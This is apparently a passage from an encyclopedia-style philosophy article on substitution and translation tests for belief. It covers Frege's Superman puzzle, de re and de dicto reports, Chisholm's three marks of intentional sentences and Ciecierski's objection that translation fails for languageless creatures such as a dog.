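# Substitution and translation tests for belief in animals and machines

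## Beliefs, belief reports and what the two tests ask

Substitution and translation tests are proposals in the philosophy of mind and language for identifying beliefs, desires and similar states through the sentences people use to report them. The substitution test is whether replacing one name in a report with another name for the same thing could make a true report false. The translation test is whether the report matches something the subject would say. Both tests grew out of work on human speakers and are hard to apply to animals and machines.

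### Intentional states and reports of them

An intentional state is a mental state that is about something, or has a content, such as a belief, desire, hope, fear or expectation. The word "intentional" comes from the Latin *tendere*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* explains through the image of a mental bow that one can aim at different targets. Franz Brentano brought the notion into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that it distinguishes the mental from the physical. Intentionality has little to do with doing things on purpose. An intention to catch a train is one intentional state among many, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the link between intentionality and intending merely peripheral.

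The content of a mental state is what the state represents to be so, and a that-clause usually states it. Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman stories, believes that Superman is strong, and the that-clause gives the content of her belief. If she instead hoped or doubted that he is strong, the content would be the same. Ciecierski (2016), in *Linguistic Criteria of Intentionality*, calls believing, hoping and doubting different psychological modes. Many philosophers take a content to be a proposition, an abstract object to which the believer stands in a relation, but others reject the relational view altogether. The tests can be stated without settling this dispute.

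A belief report is a sentence that ascribes a belief to a subject, usually in the form "S believes that p". The person making the report, the ascriber, may have different knowledge and vocabulary from the subject. Some reports have no full that-clause ("Lois believes everything Superman tells her"), but the standard form is enough for most purposes. Belief reports are one kind of intentional sentence, which is any sentence that ascribes an intentional state. Other examples are "Lois hopes that Superman will come" and "Lois knows that Superman can fly".

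### Opaque and transparent positions

Lois does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman in disguise. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are co-referring terms, which means they stand for the same thing. In most sentences, swapping them does not change whether the sentence is true. If Superman is strong, then Clark Kent is strong, whatever anyone thinks. A position in a sentence is transparent if swapping co-referring terms there cannot change the sentence's truth value, and opaque if it can. The position of the name in "Lois believes that Superman is strong" looks opaque, since that report is true and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" appears to be false.

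The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out two arguments that the second report is false, both of which trace back to a puzzle that the German logician Gottlob Frege posed in 1892. One uses Disquotation, the principle that anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong", so she believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. If the names were freely exchangeable, the first belief would imply that she also believes that Clark Kent is strong. She would then believe a proposition and its negation, and we would have to call her irrational. But Lois has made no mistake in logic; she just doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman.

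The other argument adds Converse Disquotation, the principle that someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently denies a sentence, or withholds acceptance from it, does not believe what it expresses. Lois denies "Clark Kent is strong", so she does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. If names could be exchanged freely, we would also have to say that she does believe it. We would then be contradicting ourselves rather than attributing contradictory beliefs to Lois, so this argument needs no assumption about how rational she is. Both arguments start from sentences that Lois accepts or refuses to accept, so the usual evidence for opacity is evidence about speakers.

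Frege concluded that words change their reference inside a that-clause. In "Lois believes that Superman is strong", the name "Superman" stands for a way in which Lois thinks of the man. "Clark Kent" would stand for a different way, so swapping the names changes what the sentence is about. Philosophers who follow John Stuart Mill disagree. They hold that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, so exchanging names for the same man must preserve truth even in a belief report. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) finds neither side's account satisfactory and says the apparent failure of exchange "remains a mystery".

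The substitution test can survive this dispute, which is about names. Kripke notes that even a strict follower of Mill accepts that replacing one description with another of the same thing can make a true belief report false. Suppose Clark sits at the desk next to Lois's. Lois may believe that the hero she most admires is strong without believing that the man at the next desk is strong, though both descriptions fit Clark. On either view, then, belief reports have opaque positions, and the open question is whether a proper name ever occupies one.

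Sentences and contexts in which such swaps can fail are intensional, with an s. The resemblance to "intentional", with a t, has caused much confusion. "Intensional" is a term of logic that describes language, and its opposite is "extensional". "Intentional" describes states of mind and, by extension, the sentences that ascribe them. Sentences about necessity can be intensional even though necessity is not a state of mind. To adapt an example of Kripke's, "It is necessary that the smallest prime is even" is true. If Lois's favourite number happens to be two, then "Lois's favourite number" and "the smallest prime" refer to the same number, but "It is necessary that Lois's favourite number is even" is false, because she might have preferred seven.

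The reverse mistake is to attribute a feature of a belief report to the belief itself. In *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts*, a chapter of his book *Intentionality*, Searle (1983) warns against inferring that beliefs must be intensional because reports of them are. He regards this inference as part of a wider error, the idea that one can analyse intentionality solely by examining the logical oddities of the sentences that report it. The warning is fair, but it does not rule out treating those oddities as a useful sign of intentionality, which is all that a cautious use of the substitution test requires.

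### De dicto and de re reports

The same sentence can make two kinds of belief report. McKinsey (1999), in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Berg. A viewer of a Superman story, impressed by the disguise, remarks that even clever Lois Lane believes that Superman is a reporter. The remark is true because Lois takes that man to be a reporter. But she would deny the sentence "Superman is a reporter", and someone who wanted to convey how things look to her would call the remark false.

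The viewer has made a de re report. In a de re report, the ascriber picks out a thing by any description they like and says that the subject believes something about it. In a de dicto report, the ascriber gives the content of the belief in terms that matter to the subject. Moving the name out of the that-clause makes the de re reading explicit: "Superman is such that Lois believes that he is a reporter."

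W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956, with a sentence about a man who believes that someone is a spy, that the distinction also arises when no name follows "believes that". The report "Lois believes that someone in her office can fly" is false de dicto, because Lois doesn't believe that anyone in her office can fly. It is true de re, because Clark Kent works in her office and Lois believes of him that he can fly, though she thinks of him as Superman when she believes it.

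The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* describes several ways to draw the distinction, including a grammatical one and a logical one. A report is grammatically de re if a pronoun inside the that-clause depends on a term outside it, and logically de re if it permits the exchange of co-referring terms. The viewer's remark is grammatically de dicto because "Superman" sits inside the clause, but it is logically de re as the viewer uses it, because "Clark Kent" would have served equally well. The logical standard is the relevant one for the substitution test. For Kripke, de re reports allow exchange by definition, if they make sense at all, because they concern the man himself, however anyone picks him out.

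Reports of this sort are not rare. Someone may point across the room at Clark and say "Lois believes that he is strong" without thinking that Lois would pick him out in that way. McKinsey holds that ordinary reports containing names and pronouns are typically de re, and he uses this point against followers of Mill, who explain the seeming falsity of "Lois believes that Superman is a reporter" by saying that the sentence is true but misleadingly suggests that Lois would assent to the words "Superman is a reporter". But Berg's viewer suggests no such thing. Only a hearer who has already taken the report de dicto would find that suggestion in it, and on the Millian theory a report containing a name has no de dicto reading. The objection seems a good one. It also means that the words alone do not determine whether a position is opaque, so anyone applying the tests has to settle which kind of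 report the ascriber is making before trying a swap.

### The two tests stated

The substitution test is the proposal that a state is intentional if reports of it do not allow free swapping of co-referring terms.

Lois's belief that Superman is strong passes the substitution test because de dicto belief reports are opaque, so replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" can change whether the report is true. Superman's strength does not pass, since "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" are either both true or both false. As stated, the test gives a sufficient condition for a state to be intentional. A stronger version would also make the condition necessary, but de re reports count against this. "Lois believes of Superman that he is a reporter" plainly ascribes a belief, yet any other name for Superman can replace "Superman" without changing whether the report is true.

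The translation test is the proposal that a belief report is correct only if its that-clause translates a sentence the subject would sincerely use.

Kripke's paper sets out principles that underlie our practice of reporting beliefs, including Disquotation and the principle that a translation of a true sentence is itself true. Together they explain how English speakers can report the beliefs of people who speak no English. Suppose a French reader of the comics sincerely accepts "Superman est fort". By Disquotation, applied in French, a French speaker can truly report that the reader believes it. By translation, "The reader believes that Superman is strong" is true in English. These principles let us infer a subject's belief from the subject's words, so they don't apply to a subject with no words. The translation test makes the converse claim, that a belief report is correct only if the subject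 has a matching sentence to use.

The translation test is also stronger than Converse Disquotation, which it resembles. That principle covers only a subject who competently considers a sentence and then denies it or withholds assent. It therefore yields no verdict on the beliefs of a creature that has never competently considered a sentence, whereas every report of such a creature's beliefs fails the translation test.

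The translation test needs some care even when applied to Lois. If she believes that she is falling, she would say "I am falling", so an acceptable translation has to adjust the pronouns. Berg's viewer also reports Lois's belief truly, but in words that match nothing Lois would sincerely say. A defender of the test must either limit it to de dicto reports or give up the claim that the viewer's report is true.

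### Three questions

Writers on these tests often treat three different questions as one: which sentences are intentional, whether a given belief report is true, and which systems have beliefs.

Classifying a sentence as intentional does not settle whether it is true or whether its subject has a mind. "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is intentional because it ascribes a belief. Read de dicto, it is false, even though Lois has many beliefs. "The door of Lois's office believes that Superman is strong" is also intentional, but it is false because doors have no beliefs.

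The substitution test reveals opacity only when swapping terms changes a report's truth value. This can happen with Lois, because some reports of her beliefs are true, but every report that the door believes something is false, whichever terms it uses. We still class the sentence about the door as intentional because it has the same form as the sentences about Lois. Ciecierski recommends this policy of extending the verdict on one sentence to all sentences of its form. But the verdict then concerns the verb "believes", not doors. A swap can give us information about a particular subject only if we have some independent reason to think that a report about that subject is true.

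Philosophers devised the tests to answer the first question. In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed three marks of an intentional sentence, one of which was the failure of substitution. Ciecierski introduces the appeal to translation to repair a criterion that Frederick Olafson had offered in 1975 for the same class of sentences. Such criteria seemed relevant to minds because of a further assumption, that the distinction between intentional and other states parallels the distinction between intentional and other sentences. The linguistic view of intentionality holds that one can single out intentional states in this way, by features of the sentences that report them. Anyone who accepts that assumption can easily go on to use the tests to answer the third question, that of which animals and machines have beliefs.

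We will try the two tests on four subjects. The first is a speaker of another language, such as Julius Caesar, whose beliefs about Rome we report in English although he spoke none. The second is a dog that barks at the foot of an oak because, we say, it believes that the cat is up there. The third is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature, and which people sometimes describe as "thinking" that the room is cold. The fourth is a language model, a computer program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces fluent sentences in our language, including sentences that begin "I believe that".

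## Chisholm's three marks of an intentional sentence

### Brentano's thesis and its restatement

Franz Brentano wanted psychology to have a subject matter distinct from that of physical science. In 1874 he proposed that every mental phenomenon contains something as its object. When people judge, they affirm or deny something, and when they love or desire, they love or desire something. He added that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this. The claim that all and only mental phenomena are intentional is now known as Brentano's thesis.

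Brentano called the feature "intentional inexistence". Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, explains that "inexistence" meant existence in the mental act, not failure to exist. In 1874 Brentano took the objects of mental acts to be appearances, such as colours and sounds, and his account was not prompted by thoughts about nonexistent things such as Pegasus. He took up the problem of nonexistent objects later, in remarks he published in 1911. If one house is larger than another, both must exist, but when someone thinks of a thing, only the thinker must exist. Brentano suggested that thinking of something might therefore be only "quasi-relational", similar to a relation without being one.

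Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, began from this possibility of a missing object. The Greek philosopher Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there had been none, but he could not have sat in his tub without a tub. Yet "looks for" and "sits in" have the same grammar, and both seem to relate Diogenes to something. Chisholm thought he could state the difference more precisely by asking what the sentences imply, which avoids having to decide what sort of thing a non-existent honest man is. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, adds that English-speaking philosophy after the Second World War was largely about language, and that Chisholm wanted to present Brentano's doctrine in a form such philosophers could accept.

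Crane objects that the restatement changed the subject. Brentano distinguished two kinds of phenomena, not two kinds of sentence, and later philosophers such as W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson credited him with views about verbs that he never held. Crane seems right about the history, though Chisholm was careful to call his own version "a thesis resembling that of Brentano". The change would do no harm if the sentences were a reliable guide to the phenomena, which depends on how well the marks work.

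### The three marks

The existence mark applies to simple declarative sentences that contain a name or description. A sentence bears the mark if neither it nor its contradictory implies that anything fits the name or description, and neither implies that nothing does. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" bears the mark because, whether he looked or not, there may or may not have been honest men. Without the condition on the contradictory, "Diogenes did not sit in a tub" would count as intentional, since it also leaves open whether tubs exist. Its contradictory, "Diogenes sat in a tub", implies that there was a tub, so neither sentence bears the mark.

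The truth mark applies to noncompound sentences that contain a propositional clause. A noncompound sentence does not join two or more sentences with a connective such as "and", "or" or "if", though it can contain a that-clause. A sentence has the mark if neither the sentence nor its contradictory implies that the clause is true, and neither implies that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" has the mark because James may be right or wrong. "He succeeded in visiting India" does not, because it implies that he visited India. "He is able to visit India" also fails, because its contradictory implies that he does not visit India, even though the sentence itself leaves open whether he goes. Ciecierski misquotes the mark as covering "compound" sentences, which would exclude the belief reports it was designed for.

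The substitution mark concerns two co-referring terms, *a* and *b*. Let A be a sentence containing *a*, and let B be the same sentence with *b* in its place. Then A bears the mark if

A and *a* = *b* do not together imply B.

Chisholm's example is about the American general Dwight Eisenhower, who later succeeded Harry Truman as president. "Eisenhower" and "Truman's eventual successor" therefore stand for the same man. The sentence "Most of us knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was the one in command" is true. Replacing "Eisenhower" with "Truman's eventual successor" makes it false, because in 1944 Truman was not yet president and Eisenhower did not succeed him until 1953.

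A noncompound sentence is intentional if it has any one of the three marks. A compound sentence is intentional if at least one of its components is, so "If Parsifal sought the Holy Grail, he was a Christian" is intentional because its first clause is. Ciecierski objects that this rule also makes "Grass is green or John thinks that 2 + 2 = 5" intentional, even though the fact that grass is green is enough to make it true. This result is only mildly odd, since the rule just extends to the compound a label that one of its components already has.

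The table below shows which marks each of eight sentences has, based on the sentence's form. A belief report therefore does not lose a mark just because its that-clause is a truth of arithmetic. "No clause" means that the truth mark cannot apply.

| Sentence | Existence mark | Truth mark | Substitution mark | Describes a mental state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diogenes sits in his tub. | No | No clause | No | No |
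| Diogenes looked for an honest man. | Yes | No clause | Yes | Yes |
| James believes there are tigers in India. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most of us knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was the one in command. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Caesar believed of Rome that it was beautiful. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The dog is watching the cat. | No | No clause | No | Yes |
| It is contingent that the fourth son of Socrates was born in Sparta. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
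| The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12. | No | No | Yes | Not literally, for most people |

Some of the entries under substitution need explanation. Even if the honest men are exactly the men who have never held office, Diogenes could look for an honest man without looking for a man who has never held office. Similarly, if tigers are the largest cats, James may believe that there are tigers in India without believing that the largest cats live there. The sentence about Caesar is a de re report, so any other name for Rome could be substituted without changing the sentence's truth value.

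If the marks worked perfectly, every sentence about a mental state would have at least one "Yes" and every other sentence would have none. But the sentence about the fourth son of Socrates has three, although it describes no mental state. The sentence about the dog has none, although it describes watching, which is a way of attending to something.

### Marks without minds

The sentence about Socrates comes from Ciecierski. Something is contingent if it could be true and could also be false. Socrates had three sons, and the claim that a fourth son's birth in Sparta is contingent does not imply that there was a fourth son or that there was not. The truth mark also applies, because "It is contingent that p" implies neither that p is true nor that p is false. Its denial implies neither as well, since a claim that is not contingent may be either necessary or impossible. By contrast, "It is necessary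 that p" lacks the mark because it implies p, and "It is possible that p" lacks it because its contradictory implies that p is false. The substitution mark applies too. It is contingent that the number of planets in the solar system is eight, but replacing "the number of planets in the solar system" with "eight" produces the falsehood that it is contingent that eight is eight.

In 1968 the philosopher Ausonio Marras tried to rule out this kind of case by arguing that a sentence about contingency is really a compound, "p is possible and p is not necessary". Ciecierski replies that being equivalent to a compound does not make a sentence compound, since every sentence A is equivalent to "A and A". The reply is sound, and Marras's suggestion would not help Chisholm anyway, because a compound is intentional if one of its components is, and the components here bear the substitution mark. For example,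 it is possible that the number of planets is nine, but it is not possible that eight is nine. The counterexample therefore shows that requiring all three marks together would not exclude sentences that have nothing to do with minds.

Sentences about physical dispositions raise a similar problem. C. B. Martin and K. Pfeifer argued in 1986 that the usual marks of intentionality fit such dispositions as well as they fit mental states. One of their examples, which Place reports, is an acid that was able to turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object at a certain place. Even if the only pink object there is also the only object there with a certain mass, it does not follow that the acid was able to turn the paper into the only object there with that mass.

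Place finds such examples contrived and prefers "The pane of glass is liable to break". He holds that neither this sentence nor its denial implies that the glass will break or that it will not, but he could not construct a version of it in which substitution fails. He concludes that direction towards a possible event is typical of dispositions in general, mental or physical, and that opacity is a separate matter to do with language. However, opacity is hard to find in his example because "to break" contains no name or description to exchange. If the pane is liable to become the only broken thing in the kitchen, and the only broken thing there now is the clock, it does not follow that the pane is liable to become the clock. Talk of dispositions, like talk of possibility, can be opaque because a description may fit one thing now but would fit another if circumstances were different.

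Chisholm himself noticed a smaller exception. "Some lizards look like dragons" is not about anyone's state of mind, yet neither it nor its negation implies that there are dragons or that there are none. He was willing to exempt sentences of comparison.

### Minds without marks

Ciecierski challenges the truth mark with a sentence about a politician who "fancies that immigration is harmful to the economy", which he takes to imply that immigration is not harmful. This is doubtful, because there is no contradiction in "She fancied that she heard a step on the stairs, and she had". The verb often suggests that the speaker is sceptical, but speakers can cancel that suggestion, which they could not do if it were an implication. Even if Ciecierski were right about the verb, the example would not count against Chisholm, since reports of what people fancy would still bear the substitution mark.

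"Knows" is a much clearer case, because nobody can know a falsehood. A sentence of the form "S knows that p" therefore implies p and lacks the truth mark. Chisholm knew this and used the substitution mark to count sentences with "know", "see" and "perceive" as intentional. Niel (2020), in *Intentionality and the Logico-Linguistic Commitment*, finds the move artificial. He sees no connection between the failure of substitution and the mind's being about something, and he thinks the only reason to adopt the mark is a prior decision to count knowing and perceiving as intentional. He cites the philosopher James Cornman, who concluded in 1962 that verbs such as "know" and "remember" express mental activities but are not intentional.

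Niel is right that opacity and aboutness are different properties, but there is still reason to expect opacity in reports about minds. A de dicto report conveys how the subject thinks of a thing, and a new name can misrepresent that. Sentences about necessity, by contrast, are opaque because a description can fit different things in different possible circumstances. The substitution mark covers both kinds of opacity, so it lets in sentences about necessity along with sentences about knowledge.

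Ciecierski cites the de re report "Caesar believed of Rome that it is situated on the Tiber" as an intentional sentence that lacks both the existence mark and the substitution mark. The example is imperfect because "the Tiber" is still inside the that-clause. Even if the Tiber is the longest river in central Italy, Caesar might have believed of Rome that it stood on the Tiber but not that it stood on the longest river in central Italy. "Caesar believed of Rome that it was beautiful" avoids this problem and lacks both marks. It still has the truth mark, since Caesar could have been wrong about Rome. De re belief reports therefore show that an intentional sentence can lack the existence and substitution marks, but not that it can lack all three, a possibility Ciecierski does not discuss.

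Chisholm's marks are too narrow as well as too wide, because they exclude some sentences about mental states. Place observes that the verbs of attention "watch", "look at" and "listen to" are not intentional by any criterion that philosophers have proposed. If the dog is watching the cat, there is a cat, and if the cat is also the oldest animal in the street, the dog is watching the oldest animal in the street. The mark concerning truth does not apply, because the sentence has no that-clause. "The dog sees the cat" has the same logic, and seeing a cat is as good an example as any of a mental state with an object, so the problem remains even if watching is an activity and not a mental state.

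### Attempts at repair

Marras and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed similar repairs in 1968 and 1969. On their view, a sentence is intentional if it implies a sentence that bears one of the marks. "Lois knows that Superman can fly" implies "Lois believes that Superman can fly", which bears the truth mark, so the sentence about knowing counts as intentional without any appeal to substitution. Chisholm had already noted in 1957 that sentences about perceiving imply sentences about taking something to be so. The repair handles knowledge well, but it can only add sentences to the class of intentional sentences, so it cannot remove the ones about contingency.

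The British philosopher Anthony Kenny began with sentences that have two verbs. "John began to smoke" can be expanded into "John did not smoke before a certain time and smoked after it", which refers to times and has "smoke" as its only verb. "John wanted to smoke" cannot be expanded this way. Kenny saw that sentences with "is able to" and "brings it about that" cannot be either, so he also required that substitution fail. Substitution works for "brings it about that". If Mark Antony is bringing it about that Cicero will be murdered, he is bringing it about that Tully will be, because Cicero and Tully are the same man. Ciecierski objects that the combined test excludes de re reports and sentences with a single verb, such as "Rudolf thinks of money".

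In 1971 Harold Morick applied the existence mark to verbs instead of sentences. On his criterion, a verb is intentional if at least one basic sentence containing it can be true or false whether or not the verb's object exists. "Schliemann looked for the site of Troy" would have been true whether or not there was such a site, so "looked for" is intentional. Morick offered this only as a sufficient condition. It is unclear how to apply it to "believes", because the object of that verb is a whole that-clause, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a that-clause to lack an object.

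A more promising test requires that substitution fail even between necessarily equivalent expressions. "2 + 4096 = 4098" and "2 + 8⁴ = 4098" cannot differ in truth value, but someone who has not worked out 8⁴ may believe the first and not the second. "It is contingent that" allows such exchanges, so the stricter test excludes the sentence about Socrates. Ciecierski's main counterexample is a phrase meaning "in some region". He argues that "In some region it is raining and it is not raining" can be true, if the region has wet and dry parts, whereas "In some region A is not identical with itself" cannot, although both embedded sentences are contradictions. This argument seems to depend on an ambiguity. The sentence about rain is true only if it rains in one part of the region and not in another, and on that reading the embedded sentence is not a contradiction. His stronger objection is that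 de re reports do not pass this test either.

Chisholm kept looking for a criterion. Jaegwon Kim, a colleague at Brown University in the early 1960s, recalled that Chisholm brought a new definition to every meeting of his seminar and challenged those present to refute it, which they mostly did. By Kim's account, the last criterion concerned phrases that turn one sentence into another, such as "Lois believes that". It counts such a phrase M as intentional if M(p) is contingent for every sentence p. On a common view of necessity, "It is necessary that p" is never contingent, but "Lois believes that p" seems contingent whatever p is. Kim rejected the criterion because he thought nobody can believe a contradiction. Ciecierski disagrees with him about contradictions but objects that this criterion, too, excludes "knows", since "Lois knows that 2 + 2 = 5" could not be true.

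In 1986 Chisholm wrote that the attempt to view intentionality in this way "was misguided". The failure of these definitions does not prove that a better one is impossible, as Ciecierski concedes. But they failed on a small set of recurring cases, chiefly modal sentences, knowledge and de re reports, and a revision that dealt with one of these usually left another untouched. (Frederick Olafson's criterion, which depends on what the subject would say, raises the separate problem of subjects that say nothing.)

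### The cash register

"The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" is Chisholm's example of an intentional sentence about something with no mind. He does not specify which mark it has, but it must be the substitution mark, since "knows" lacks the other two. Although 12 is the number of months in a year, we would not infer that the register knows that 7 and 5 are the number of months in a year.

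This did not worry Chisholm, because he thought we could restate the sentence without the verb "knows": if someone presses the keys marked "7" and "5", the register will produce a slip marked "12". The new sentence is a compound, and neither of its components has any of the three marks of an intentional sentence. The quoted numerals allow substitution because each quoted expression names printed characters, and we can replace it with any other name for those characters. For "12", we could use "the numeral one followed by the numeral two", but not "the number of months in a year", which names the number.

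Chisholm treats a weapon in the same way. "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston" has the existence mark, because it leaves open whether there will be any such destruction. He restates it as saying that Boston would be destroyed if the weapon were suitably placed. This is a little stronger than the original, since a capable weapon may still misfire. The restatement of the cash register sentence is not an exact equivalent either. When the paper roll runs out, no slip appears, but people who speak of what the register knows would hardly say that it has forgotten how to add. This difference does not matter, because they could drop the verb "knows" and still describe everything the machine does, with a remark about the paper if necessary.

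A cashier is harder to treat in this way. If we ask him for the sum of 7 and 5, he will say "12", provided he hears the question correctly, wants to answer and does not intend to mislead us. Each of these conditions is about his state of mind. In most of the rest of the chapter, Chisholm attacks attempts to define belief and expectation through behaviour without such conditions.

The restated version of Brentano's thesis has two parts. The first is that we never need intentional sentences to describe what is not psychological. The second is that to describe beliefs, desires and the like, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we do not need for anything else. Chisholm included the special terms because anyone can invent a vocabulary that avoids the marks. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, we could say that his perceptual environment is "deer-inclusive".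 The new sentence has none of the marks, but it describes the same mental state, and its technical terms are of no use for describing rocks or rivers.

In both examples the marks give the wrong answer, and we correct it by checking whether the sentence can be paraphrased. The sentence about the register bears a mark, but we can replace it with one about keys and slips. The sentence about the deer bears no mark, but we cannot replace it with anything in ordinary physical vocabulary. So the thesis depends on whether a sentence can be paraphrased, and opacity only helps us find sentences that may need a paraphrase. *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* distinguishes Chisholm's claim that all and only psychological sentences are intentional from his claim that no intentional sentence about psychology is equivalent to a nonintentional one. The paper regards the second as more plausible and interesting.

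Paraphrase also helps distinguish contingency from belief. A philosopher willing to speak of possible situations can replace "It is contingent that the number of planets is eight" with "In some possible situation there are eight planets, and in another there are not". The corresponding paraphrase for Lois, "Superman is strong in every situation compatible with what Lois believes", still contains "believes". Many philosophers distrust talk of possible situations, but this contrast does not depend on opacity.

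The appeal to paraphrase has two weaknesses. First, the dissertation *Chisholm on Intentionality* (1982) discusses the objection that some things other than minds may also require intentional description. If they do, a failure to paraphrase would not be evidence of a mind. Second, whether a paraphrase seems to leave nothing out depends on what we already believe. We accept the sentence about keys and slips because we already think the register doesn't literally know any arithmetic. Someone who thought it did would say that the sentence omits the most interesting fact about the machine.

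### From the logic of a sentence to its truth

Even a perfect set of marks would not tell us which things have beliefs. Under the substitution mark, "x believes that *a* is F" is opaque if this sentence and *a* = *b* do not together imply "x believes that *b* is F". The implication fails if the first two could be true while the last is false, even if this never happens and is possible only for some x.

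The report about Lois's office door is opaque in this sense, though doors have no beliefs. To argue from a report's opacity that the state it reports exists, one therefore also needs the premise that some report of this kind about the subject is true. Anyone who accepts that premise has already accepted that the subject has the state.

Searle's distinction between intensional reports and intentional states explains why the marks cannot provide that premise. In *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts* he separates three sets of questions: what features intentional states have, how ordinary speech represents those features, and how a formal system such as the predicate calculus could best represent them. Chisholm's marks belong to the study of ordinary speech. Caesar's belief about Rome illustrates the difference. One historian reports that Caesar believed that Rome was beautiful,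 and another reports that Caesar believed of the future capital of Italy that it was beautiful. The de dicto report is opaque and the de re report is transparent, but both can be true because of the same belief. The belief did not change when the second historian chose different words. (Searle allows that some mental states are themselves intensional. A plausible example is Lois's belief that her editor believes that Superman is strong, since what she believes is itself about a belief.)

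Whether a belief report is transparent or opaque is therefore no evidence of whether its subject has a mind. If we could report a dog's beliefs only de re, the reports would lack the substitution mark, but the dog might still have beliefs. And "The dog believes that the cat is in the oak" has the same form as "The thermostat believes that the room is cold", so the two sentences bear the same marks. Someone who accepts the first and rejects the second must have learned something about dogs and thermostats, because the logic of "believes" is the same in both.

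## The translation test and subjects without a language

### Olafson's criterion and its repair

Chisholm's substitution mark is purely negative: in an intentional sentence, a swap of co-referring terms can fail. In 1975 Frederick Olafson, in an article on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, connected the failure to the believer's own words. If I say "I believe that A is C" without knowing that A and B are equivalent, nobody can infer that I believe that B is C. Ciecierski reads this as a positive criterion, which also specifies when a swap is legitimate. An intentional sentence is one that allows a swap of A for B only if both of these conditions hold:

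- the subject is disposed to use A in a sincere statement of the belief;
- the subject knows that A and B are equivalent.

Lois would sincerely say "Superman is strong", but she does not know that Superman is Clark Kent, so we cannot swap the names in a de dicto report of her belief. The criterion also handles sentences about contingency better than Chisholm's marks did, because a sentence such as "It is contingent that the number of planets is eight" involves no believer whose words or knowledge could make a swap legitimate. De re reports are still a problem, because they allow swaps regardless of what the subject knows.

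Olafson stated his point in the first person, where the believer makes the report and so uses the same words. Ciecierski's counterexample is in the third person. From "Caesar believed that Rome was a city in Italy" we readily infer "Caesar believed that Rome was a town in Italy", because we treat "city" and "town" as near equivalents. But Caesar was never disposed to say "Rome is a city in Italy", and he knew nothing about those English words. We can swap the words in the report although Caesar meets neither condition, so the criterion wrongly excludes the report from the intentional sentences.

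Our inference relies on Caesar's Latin. He would sincerely have called Rome an *urbs* in Italy, and Ciecierski supposes that he knew *urbs* and *oppidum* to be near equivalents. (A Latinist may object that Caesar's own war memoirs use *oppidum* for the fortified towns of Gaul, but any suitable pair of words would do.) Ciecierski therefore replaces A and B in the two conditions by A\* and B\*, their translations into the subject's language:

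- the subject is disposed to use A\* in a sincere statement of belief that translates into the ascriber's that-clause;
- the subject knows that A\* and B\* are equivalent.

The first of these conditions is the translation test, which is a proposal about when a belief report is correct. Olafson's criterion, in its original or repaired form, is instead a proposal about which sentences are intentional.

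Ciecierski has further objections to the repaired version. It covers only statements of belief, so it leaves out sentences such as "Rudolf thinks of money". He also imagines someone who holds a belief, knows that two terms are equivalent, and still fails to hold the belief that results from swapping them. This case is less damaging than he suggests. As he words the criterion, a swap is legitimate *only if* the conditions hold, and a careless thinker who meets both conditions and still resists the swap does not violate that. (His complaint that the criterion relies on "knows", itself an intentional verb, belongs with the charge of circularity.)

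### The argument from creatures without a language

Ciecierski's main objection is that the notion of translation is "useless" when the subject is a creature without a language, so the criterion is not necessary for intentional sentences. The dog barking at the foot of the oak is an example of such a subject.

1. "The dog believes that the cat is in the oak" is an intentional sentence.
2. It allows some swaps. Anyone who accepts it will also accept "The dog believes that the cat is in the oak tree".
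3. Under the repaired criterion, an intentional sentence allows a swap only if the subject is disposed to use a translation of the original term in a sincere statement.
4. The dog has no language, so it has no translation of "oak" and makes no statements.
5. Therefore the sentence about the dog is intentional but does not meet the criterion.

Ciecierski does not state the premise about swaps, but the argument needs it. If the report about the dog allowed no swaps, it would trivially meet a condition of the form "allows a swap only if". Even if a condition about translating into a non-existent language is meaningless rather than false, the criterion does not classify a clear case, and a sentence can still be intentional without meeting it.

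The conclusion is that a sentence can be intentional without meeting the criterion. The argument leaves open whether meeting it is sufficient, and it does not imply that dogs have beliefs. We could make the same argument about "The door of Lois's office believes that the cat is in the oak", since doors have no language either, and nobody would conclude that the door has beliefs.

The comparison with the door also shows that calling the sentence intentional should mean only that it ascribes a belief, truly or falsely. A sceptic about animal minds has to accept this premise, because there would be no point in denying "The dog believes that the cat is in the oak" if it didn't ascribe a belief. If the premise meant that the sentence truly ascribes a belief to the dog, the argument would assume what the sceptic denies.

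Ciecierski's list of clear cases contains sentences about Barack Obama, Donald Trump and someone called Justin, but none about an animal. The premise therefore has to depend on grammatical form. "The dog believes that the cat is in the oak" has the same form as "Justin believes that New York is bigger than Toronto", so if one is intentional, the other is too.

But a defender of Olafson could also appeal to form, by borrowing Ciecierski's policy of extending a verdict on one sentence to every sentence of the same form. Some reports about Caesar meet the repaired criterion, and the report about the dog has the same form, so it counts as intentional too. This reply seems fair. If it is, Ciecierski's objection defeats a criterion that applies to individual sentences, but not one that applies to forms of sentence. However, the verdict on the report about the dog would then depend entirely on the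 reports about Caesar.

### Failing a test and falling outside it

The argument does not refute the translation test unless one adds the premise that some report of a dog's beliefs is true. A defender of the test can agree that "The dog believes that the cat is in the oak" is an intentional sentence but say that it is false, as is every other report of a dog's beliefs, because the dog has no sentence for the that-clause to translate.

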